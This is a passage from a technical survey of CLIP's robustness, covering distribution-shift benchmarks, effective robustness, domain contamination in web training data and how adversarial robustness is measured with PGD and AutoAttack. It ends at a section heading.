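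ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes the images as hand-drawn sketches, while *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also lists paintings and illustrations. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, leaving out mirrored duplicates and one wrongly collected class, so good results on both sets are not independent evidence.

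ObjectNet consists of photographs that paid workers took of household objects in their own homes, following instructions about the room, the object's rotation and the camera angle. For example, a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. A classifier may rely on the usual link between an object and its surroundings, and these photographs break that link.

A test set with fewer classes gives the model fewer wrong answers to choose from, so its scores are not comparable with those on the full ImageNet. Researchers usually correct for this by recomputing the standard ImageNet score on the matching classes. For comparison with ImageNet-R, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses only the ImageNet validation images from the same 200 classes and restricts the model's choices to those classes.

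### Domain collections and WILDS

PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet come from research on domain generalisation, in which researchers train a model on several labelled domains and test it on a new one. DomainBed, a software suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020, runs this leave-one-domain-out test on these and other datasets with the same network and the same amount of tuning for every method. It also requires researchers to state whether they chose their settings using spare images from the training domains, a held-out training domain, or the test domain itself, the last of which gives an optimistic figure. According to Taori and colleagues, ordinary training did as well as or better than the eight specialised algorithms compared under these conditions.

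Researchers do not train zero-shot CLIP on any of the four PACS domains, so they can score it on all of them. Comparing that result with a DomainBed score means comparing a model trained on 400 million web images with one trained on three labelled domains. CLIP's web images may also include some that resemble the held-out domain.

WILDS, a 2021 benchmark, uses data shifts that arise in practice. Its ten datasets include tissue slides from different hospitals, animal photographs from different camera traps and satellite images from different years and regions. In a typical test, researchers train a model on slides from some hospitals and score it on slides from another. For satellite images, the main score is accuracy in the worst region. This measure is closer to the worst-case definition of domain generalisation than the average accuracy commonly reported for PACS.

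### Synthetic corruptions

ImageNet-C has 15 main corruption types and four extra ones, which is why some papers count 19. Its original score, the mean corruption error, compares a model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption type $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate at severity $s$, it is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

and the final figure averages this ratio over the types. Lower is better, and 100% means as many errors as AlexNet. Many papers report average accuracy instead, for which higher is better. The file format matters too. The public images are JPEG files, so compression comes on top of every other corruption, and Taori and colleagues tested most types both with and without this extra step.

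ImageNet-C was a test of unfamiliar damage for models that had learned from ImageNet's clean photographs. The web, however, is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found images resembling those of ImageNet-C in LAION-400M, an open collection of image-text pairs for training CLIP-type models. They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even online:

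- **Mosaic** rebuilds the image from small pictures of matching colour.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the image and its colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping figures such as stars and circles.
- **Stickers** pastes patches of other images over it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

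Each distortion has five intensities. The test groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as "bird" and "tool", so that people can take it too.

To check that the new images are unfamiliar, Li, Klein and colleagues compared both benchmarks with LAION using the FID, a measure of the distance between two image collections in a network's embedding space. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point to the lower accuracies on LAION-C, but that is weaker evidence, because a distortion can also lower accuracy by destroying the object. They addressed this by fine-tuning a large CLIP-based model on distorted training images. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so enough of the object remained to recognise it.

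Nineteen people also classified the images in a darkened laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did far better on the other three distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues interpret this as real progress in handling unexpected input, and familiarity with the distortions alone can't easily explain it. But many of the 58 models had been further trained on ImageNet labels, and the test images come from ImageNet's validation set. The result is therefore better evidence about web-trained vision models in general than about zero-shot classification.

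### The three tests in prompt-learning papers

Prompt learning adapts CLIP to a task with a few labelled images. It replaces the hand-written words "a photo of a" with a short series of trainable embeddings and leaves both encoders unchanged. Papers on such methods usually report three tests, which change different things:

| Test | Training data for the prompt | Test data | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
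| Base-to-new | Half of a dataset's classes, usually 16 images each | The other half | Classes |
| Cross-dataset | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | Ten other datasets, such as pets, aircraft and satellite images | Classes and usually the domain |
| Domain generalisation | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | ImageNet-V2, -Sketch, -A and -R | Domain or image selection |

Only the last test measures cross-domain generalisation. In the base-to-new test, the classes are new to the learned prompt, but CLIP may have learned them well in its original training. This test mainly shows whether tuning the prompt damages what CLIP could already do.

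That damage can be large. In the 2022 paper on the prompt-learning method CoCoOp, an earlier method, CoOp, raised average accuracy over 11 datasets from CLIP's 69.34% to 82.69% on the base classes, but lowered it from 74.22% to 63.22% on the new classes. Researchers commonly combine the two accuracies, $b$ and $n$, in their harmonic mean, $2bn/(b+n)$, which penalises a low value of either. Here the harmonic means are almost equal, 71.70% for CLIP and 71.66% for CoOp, even though plain CLIP is clearly the better choice for anyone who expects new classes.

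### Effective and relative robustness

Ranking models by their accuracy on these test sets can hide how much accuracy each model loses under the shift. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point better on shifted data, but it lost 14 points where A lost 5. B's lead may come entirely from being a better classifier in general.

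Ranking models by how much accuracy they lose does not measure robustness, because a model that guesses at random on both sets loses nothing. Each model's loss has to be compared with the normal loss for models of the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, using 78 ImageNet models trained without extra data or special robustness methods. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNet-V2, with an $r^2$ of 1.00, and the $r^2$ on ObjectNet was 0.95.

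Effective robustness, ρ, is the distance of a model from this curve. Relative robustness, τ, is the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns a model $f$ into a new model $f'$:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),\qquad \tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted set. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues give a straight-line version of the curve, $\beta(x)=1.11x-20.2$, with accuracies in percent. If the shifted set in the example were ImageNet-V2, the line would predict 68.6% for model A and 79.7% for model B, so ρ would be +6.4 points for A and −3.7 points for B.

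The straight line fails for weak models, predicting a negative accuracy for a model with a standard accuracy of 15%. Taori and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy $p$ (as a fraction) to its logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, before fitting the line, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. A single line still does not fit ImageNet-A, where the trend bends sharply at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to filter the images.

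The two measures capture different things, as some invented results on ImageNet-V2 illustrate. The starting model scores 80% on ImageNet and lies exactly on the line.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by β | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.0 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 0 | – |
| After method 1 | 85.0 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 0 | +5.6 |
| After method 2 | 66.0 | 56.1 | 53.1 | +3.0 | −12.5 |
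| After method 3 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 68.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |

Method 1 improves accuracy on both standard and shifted data, and the gain on shifted data is what one would expect from the gain on standard data. Method 2 has a positive ρ only because it lowers standard accuracy more than shifted accuracy, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who needs correct answers. Taori and colleagues ask for both values to be positive, as they are for method 3.

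Real models can show the same pattern as method 2. Taori and colleagues tested ResNet-50 models with adversarial training on two sets of neighbouring video frames. These models had an average ρ of +4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and averages of +3.9 and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. They lost less accuracy than expected when tested on each model's worst frame, but on average they classified fewer of those frames correctly than an ordinary ResNet-50 did.

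Few of the 204 models in the full study did well on both measures. Training on more data was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always help. For example, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23 on ImageNet-V2. Cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but did not change ρ. The number of images alone therefore does not seem to determine robustness.

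### CLIP's original result

Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in early 2021 and compared their best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet labels that had the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
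| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |

The two models have equal standard accuracy, so β predicts the same value for both, whatever its exact shape. The last column therefore also shows the difference in effective robustness. These gains were far larger than those of most earlier methods. Radford and colleagues wrote that CLIP shrinks the "robustness gap", the shortfall on shifted data, by up to 75%, though on ImageNet-V2 it shrank by only about half, from 11.9 points to 6.1.

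OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, explains this by likening ordinary models to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. Zero-shot CLIP never trained on the benchmark, so its score should be more representative. To test this idea, OpenAI trained a linear classifier with ImageNet labels on top of CLIP's image embeddings. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. The encoder was the same, so the ImageNet gain came from learning from its labels and did not carry over to the shifted sets. This fits the explanation but does not show why zero-shot CLIP did so well on sketches.

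Results for smaller CLIP models are more mixed. Wang and colleagues found positive effective robustness (ρ) for every CLIP model on natural shifts, and positive relative robustness (τ) on every natural-shift dataset except ImageNet-V2. They use τ loosely, to compare CLIP with a standard model of the same design. The ImageNet-V2 shift is mild, so CLIP's smaller drop in accuracy does not make up for its lower accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP with a ResNet-50 scores 59.85% on ImageNet and 52.64% on ImageNet-V2, where the straight line predicts 46.2%, so ρ is about +6. A standard ResNet-50 scores 76.13% on ImageNet and should reach about 64% on ImageNet-V2, so τ is about −11.

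### Objection: the answer depends on the reference test

Effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy to measure how well a model performs on familiar data. This is reasonable for models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was not trained on it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a different reference replaces ImageNet accuracy.

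They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million image-text pairs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. They also built a second reference test from YFCC by matching captions with ImageNet class names and holding out some of the images. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models mostly lay above the trend of the ImageNet models and looked more robust, but the order reversed when YFCC was the reference. This happened because a model scores worse on a reference that differs from its training data, so the trend predicts lower accuracy for it on the shifted set.

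The remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both references at once. With $x$ and $y$ for the two accuracies, Shi and colleagues fit a plane instead of a line:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b$$

For models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture of the two, ImageNet accuracy alone explained little of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.216. Adding accuracy on a LAION test set raised the $R^2$ to 0.982. When the prediction used both accuracies, the average effective robustness of the LAION-trained CLIP models over four shifted sets fell from 5.96 points to zero. ImageNet classifiers trained without language also looked unusually robust on CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of CIFAR-10, until the prediction included their ImageNet accuracy.

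CLIP still classifies far more sketches correctly than a ResNet-101 does, but given the plane, this is no longer evidence that CLIP's training method adds robustness beyond what its data provide. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. CLIP models and ordinary classifiers trained on the same captioned ImageNet images followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

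*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) still measures shifts from ImageNet. By that measure, most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than supervised ones, though the paper acknowledges that this advantage disappears with YFCC as the source. Using ImageNet alone is defensible for studying what differs inside those models, but the two-reference version is a better test of a claim about the training method. That version requires knowing the training data, which OpenAI never released for CLIP, so Shi and colleagues could apply it only to models trained on open collections, not to the original CLIP.

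### Objection: rankings can change with the strength of the shift

ImageNet-Sketch, PACS and WILDS each test a largely fixed amount of each kind of shift. ImageNet-C has five severities, but papers usually average the results across them. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the result at one strength of shift predicts the result at the next.

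They added random noise to MNIST's handwritten digits in ten equal steps. Models learned from clean digits and the lightest noise, either by ordinary training or by one of more than 20 domain-generalisation methods. For each method, the researchers picked the three models that did best at step 4 and followed them to steps 5 and 6. Some of the average accuracies were:

| Network and method | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
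|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

CAD, Mixup and spectral decoupling are three of the specialised methods. At step 4, CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup, so a benchmark that stopped there would rank CAD first or show a tie. At step 6, CAD is more than ten points behind. The two ResNet-50 methods are also nearly level at step 4 and more than 20 points apart at step 6. Using a larger network did not prevent these gaps from appearing after step 4.

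Results at a strong shift do not always carry over to a weaker one either. Training on very noisy digits helped with lightly noisy ones. But training on the strongest rotations of digits could lead to lower accuracy on the mildest rotations than training on upright digits alone. In simulated low-light photographs, training on the darkest images reduced accuracy even on normal ones.

CLIP's image encoders were fragile in some of these tests. Li, Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of clean digits and compared it with the same type of network trained from scratch. The two did equally well on clean digits. With a ResNet-50, CLIP fell more than 40 points behind under the lightest noise. Under rotation, CLIP was only slightly worse at mild angles and much better at large ones. The researchers suspect that noise of this kind was very rare in CLIP's training data.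 This explanation is in some tension with the finding in *LAION-C* that noisy images are easy to find online, although noisy photographs may do little to prepare a model for noisy digits. The linear classifier had also seen only clean digits, so it may account for part of the fragility, and zero-shot CLIP, which has no such classifier, could behave differently.

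## Does CLIP generalise to new domains, or has it already seen them?

A test of cross-domain generalisation requires a domain that is new to the model. ImageNet-Sketch is new to a classifier trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. But CLIP learned from web images, which include many drawings, cartoons and paintings. It may score well on sketches because it can apply what it learned from photographs, or because it has already learned from sketches.

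Domain contamination occurs when the training data include images from a domain that the test treats as unseen. It differs from test-set leakage, in which the training data include copies of the test images. For example, a model tested on sketches may have been trained on millions of other sketches, even if none of the test images were in its training data.

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so other researchers study the question by training their own CLIP models on open datasets, whose contents they can control.

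### Tracing the advantage to the training images

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, the source of those images, the captions, the prompts at test time and the contrastive matching task.

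Researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained both CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on those images. The captions made no difference to effective robustness. Starting the CLIP models from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the varied web images and dropping nearly all the language. They took an image encoder trained on YFCC-15M images without text and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million images with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

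The other candidate explanations for CLIP's robustness also failed, leaving only the source of the training images. Some of the more than one hundred prompt variations raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness, and earlier work had found that shrinking a training set does not change effective robustness.

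This conclusion doesn't explain why web images help. A model might learn from varied photographs to recognise a dog in any style, or its web training data might already include many drawings of dogs.

### Removing the images closest to the test set

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M for the images most similar to each test image, measuring similarity by the cosine between CLIP embeddings. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in LAION-400M, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

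This correlation could arise without memorising, since popular subjects may be both easier to recognise and more often copied. The researchers therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with most duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. The remaining data were no more similar to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet is.

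This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, far more than the duplicates alone. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP still led by about 30 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images was not the main explanation for CLIP's performance, and credited the scale and diversity of the data instead.

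But the procedure deletes a drawing only if it closely resembles a particular test image. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes similar sketches of dogs from the training data but leaves sketches of other animals and objects. The researchers acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured accuracy on an unseen domain. That would require a nearly perfect sketch detector and a decision on whether, say, a tattoo counts as a sketch.

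### Removing the whole domain

A largely overlapping team built such a detector the following year. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) divided images mainly by texture. "Natural" images are photographs or realistic computer graphics that keep fine texture. "Renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art, have flat or simplified texture. Collages, images of text and borderline cases count as "ambiguous".

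The team labelled 19,000 random LAION-200M images by hand and trained classifiers on 13,000 of them. They set the threshold for "natural" to give 98% precision on held-out images, meaning that 98% of the images the classifier accepted as natural really were. It found only 41% of the natural images. This was a sensible trade-off because leaving out photographs harms the experiment much less than letting in sketches. They used a separate classifier for renditions, also at 98% precision.

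| Training set | Renditions, strict threshold | Renditions, default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 7.90% | 13.86% |
| LAION-200M after the 2023 removal for six test sets | 6.40% | 11.83% |
| ImageNet | 0.40% | 1.18% |

The strict figures are lower bounds, so LAION-200M contains at least 16 million renditions, and the 2023 procedure did not remove most of them.

The team used the strict classifiers to extract LAION-Natural (57 million natural images) and LAION-Rendition (16 million renditions). They trained one CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on LAION-Natural and another on 57 million random images from LAION-200M. For a third model, they replaced 13 million images in LAION-Natural with renditions.

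The test sets needed cleaning too. In several of them, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the images belonged to the wrong domain. The team reported accuracy both on the standard sets and on versions without these strays, averaged over five natural test sets and seven rendition sets:

| Training data, 57 million images each | Natural, standard | Renditions, standard | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
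|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP did about as well on photographs but lost roughly half its accuracy on renditions. The loss was larger on the cleaned test sets, presumably because stray photographs in the uncleaned sets had raised this model's score.

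The last row helps rule out other ways filtering might have damaged LAION-Natural, such as by leaving only dull photographs. Swapping in renditions restored the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy on natural images, so the lack of renditions probably caused the drop. The random sample did equally well with an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions, although its many ambiguous images probably helped.

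CLIP's score of 17.8% on the unseen domain was well above chance, which is below 1% with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions. CLIP evidently learns something about drawings from photographs, though it learns much more efficiently from drawings themselves.

The result also doesn't explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the natural-only models had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION data. Contamination with renditions therefore can't account for CLIP's lead on ObjectNet. Training photographs of chairs lying on their sides might account for it, but that can't be tested with a classifier that only separates photographs from drawings.

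The experiment's largest training set had only 57 million images, about a seventh as many as the original CLIP's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger sets because the relative loss barely changed between 4 million and 57 million images. This is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. They also studied only one main pair of domains, which people can tell apart fairly easily. It would be much harder to build a detector for "unusual camera angle" or "photographed in another country".

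### Training on some domains and testing on another

LAION-Natural excludes every drawn or painted style at once. The usual leave-one-domain-out test is easier because it leaves out only one style, so the model can learn from the others. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ran the leave-one-domain-out test with CLIP.

They combined captioned ImageNet photographs with images from DomainNet, keeping the total size of the training sets comparable. The test used 15 classes, such as banana, lion and saxophone, but the model had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. These are the average accuracies over three training runs with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

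| Test domain | Trained on natural images only | Trained on all domains except the test domain | Trained on all domains, with the tested classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% |
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Quick doodles | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% |

Training on other styles closed a little over 40% of the gap between the first and last columns for sketches and clip art, but none of it for paintings and very little for doodles. The most useful styles to add were clip art and paintings for sketches, and sketches for clip art, so CLIP seems to generalise best to a new style when it has trained on a similar one.

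When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of DomainNet's 330 other classes to the training data, accuracy on sketches of the 15 test classes was 28.1%, unexpectedly lower than the 30.1% without any sketches. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of those 330 classes, which is wrong for every test image. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when the training sketches showed objects that were not among the possible answers.

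Compositional generalisation means recognising a known class in a known style when the two never occurred together in training. It may explain why CLIP did so well in the 2023 experiment. Close matches to the test sketches of dogs had been removed from the training data, but photographs of dogs and sketches of cats remained, and CLIP could combine them.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data, and could predict its accuracy from how often each object had appeared there. But their evidence is about pairs of objects, and combining an object with a style may be harder. In one of the doodle experiments, a model scored 50.7% on the classes whose doodles it had trained on and 1.7% on the others.

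The domain mixtures were small, with base datasets of about 0.5 to 10 million images, and the test covered only 15 classes. Varied domains also helped with other image encoders, but sometimes only slightly. With a small Vision Transformer, accuracy on unseen sketches rose from 5.9% to 8.2%.

### Evidence from models already trained on web data

Retraining a full-size CLIP without certain domains takes a lot of compute, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing model forget them. They trained CLIP's image encoder so that a classifier could not tell its embeddings of DomainNet images from its embeddings of random noise. At the same time, they continued ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve the model's other abilities.

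Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and on its doodles from 12.1% to 0.3%. But accuracy on its photographs also fell, from 80.5% to 73.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only slightly, from 32.3% to 30.7%. The procedure seems to have damaged the model's performance on DomainNet more than its general knowledge of sketches. This result is weaker evidence than results from a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

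Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, argue that whether the pretraining data contains similar images matters less than how well the model learned them. They studied CLIP models fine-tuned on some domains and tested on another. A test image's similarity to its nearest LAION image predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a test image and its correct class name before fine-tuning, predicted accuracy much better.

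They split the DomainBed datasets by this measure. CLIPood, one of the best fine-tuning methods, scored 84.7% on well-aligned images and 57.1% on poorly aligned ones. Part of this drop occurs because the poorly aligned images are harder, since even a model fine-tuned on the test domain fell from 91.0% to 75.8%. Alignment measures how well CLIP already handles an image, whatever the reason, so it can't be used to tell whether the domain was in the training data. The result mainly shows that fine-tuning helps little with images CLIP already handled poorly.

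### Does it matter why CLIP recognises sketches?

Someone using CLIP to sort sketches may not care whether it generalises to them or has trained on millions like them, because the labels are just as accurate either way. *Contextures* (2025) goes further, arguing that a foundation model's training set is so large that test samples are very unlikely to fall outside it. That would leave only changes in the proportions of familiar kinds of data to study.

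That answer works well only for styles that are common online. Teterwak and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, without fine-tuning. It scored 97.0% on PACS, about the same as a model fine-tuned on the test domain (97.2%). On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, it scored 33.2%, against 92.4% for the fine-tuned model. Some of that gap may come from the fine-tuned model's familiarity with the camera locations, but nobody could have predicted OpenCLIP's low score from its PACS result.

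The cause therefore matters to anyone using a score on one domain to predict accuracy on another. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), broad training makes many target domains less unfamiliar, but it can also make a model look robust because the benchmark resembles its training data.

### What a cross-domain score can show

For a model trained on web data, an ImageNet-Sketch score measures how well the model recognises ImageNet classes in sketches, but does not separate what the model transferred from photographs from what it learned from other sketches. In the LAION experiment, a model trained without renditions reached 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for one trained with them, so transfer from photographs could account for less than half of the accuracy. That proportion applies to one model size and one pair of domains, so using it to correct other scores would be a mistake.

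Collecting new test images prevents leakage but not domain contamination, because a model trained on sketches has already seen the domain that a new sketch belongs to. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found the same problem in pretrained models that forecast time series. The test data did not exist when the models were trained, but the models still gained most on a domain that made up much of one model's training data.

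A claim that a model generalises to a new domain needs evidence about its training data. The developer can search the data for that domain with a classifier, or remove the domain and retrain the model. If two models trained on the same images, a difference in their scores on sketches can at least be attributed to the training method or the network. Otherwise, the better model may just have trained on more sketches.

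## How is robustness to adversarial attack measured in a zero-shot model?

The usual measure of adversarial robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Undefended CLIP scores close to zero, even when the changes to the images are too small for a person to see. A defended model's score depends heavily on how the test is set up. For example, published averages for TeCoA, a 2023 defence that trains CLIP's image encoder on adversarial examples, range from 6.5% to 31.9% under the same limit on how much an image may be changed.

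### What a threat model states

A threat model describes what the attacker may do. It must specify how to measure the size of a change (the norm), the largest change allowed (the budget ε), what the attacker knows, and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer.

Most tests of CLIP use the ℓ∞ norm, which limits each pixel value separately. Under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall length, a few pixels may change a lot if the others barely change. Here is what common ℓ∞ budgets mean for a pixel value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and how long the perturbation of a 224 by 224 image can become in the ℓ2 norm (with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1):

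| Budget ε | Allowed range for a value of 120 | Share of the full scale | Largest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 119 to 121 | 0.4% | 1.5 |
| 2/255 | 118 to 122 | 0.8% | 3.0 |
| 4/255 | 116 to 124 | 1.6% | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 112 to 128 | 3.1% | 12.2 |

Schlarmann and colleagues judge changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible, and think an attentive viewer could notice 4/255.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. Robust accuracy normally refers to untargeted attacks, which are easier for the attacker. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) compared several attacks on an undefended CLIP ViT-B/32 at 4/255 on six datasets. CLIP kept 0.03% accuracy under an untargeted attack and 0.21% under a targeted one. A third attack used no labels and pushed each image's embedding as far as possible from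 its starting point. CLIP kept 10.04% accuracy under this attack, presumably because moving an embedding as far as possible does not always bring it nearer to a wrong class.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for a harmful perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first computes the text embeddings of all the class prompts and holds them fixed. CLIP then behaves like an ordinary classifier with one score per class, and only the image can change. The attacker also needs a loss $L$ that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class $y$. PGD repeats one update:

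$$x^{(i+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(i)}+\gamma\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(i)},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it moves every value by a small step γ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then brings any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid brightness range, back within those limits.

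Su and Balogh use an attack that can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. It starts from a random point within that limit and takes ten steps of 1/255. A pixel value that started unchanged could reach the limit after four steps in the same direction, and the remaining steps let the attack change direction as the gradient changes.

The perturbation is specific to the list of classes, because the loss compares the prompt for the correct class with the prompts for the others. A zero-shot model's robust accuracy therefore varies with the set of prompts, as its clean accuracy does.

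### Why AutoAttack became the usual standard

With too few steps, a poor step size or an unsuitable loss, PGD fails on images that a better attack would break, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output exact sentences of their choice, using image perturbations of up to 2/255. The attack succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 steps and in all of them with 10,000.

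CLIP's scoring rule can also hinder PGD. CLIP multiplies its similarities by about 100, so a lead of 0.1 over a single competing label already gives a probability of 99.995%. The usual loss is then almost flat, and its gradient can round to zero.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces the dependence on such choices. It runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size;
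- the same attack with a loss that compares the leading scores with one another, so that multiplying them all by 100 makes no difference;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square, which changes random square patches and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image, and the image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. AutoAttack has few settings to tune, so evaluators are less likely to weaken it by accident.

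In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) tested the same methods with both kinds of attack at 1/255, on 16 datasets. Undefended CLIP averaged 4.90% under PGD with 100 steps and 0.09% under AutoAttack. On STL-10, a set of everyday objects and animals, it fell from 26.11% to 0.03%. TeCoA fell only from 28.06% to 26.55%. FARE, the defence Schlarmann and colleagues developed, rose from 18.25% to 19.78%. A stronger attack shouldn't raise the same model's score, so the two tests probably differed in more than the attack.

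Because AutoAttack is slow, many papers run a reduced version of it. Schlarmann and colleagues run only its first two attacks, with 100 steps each, on 1,000 images per dataset.

### Attackers who know less

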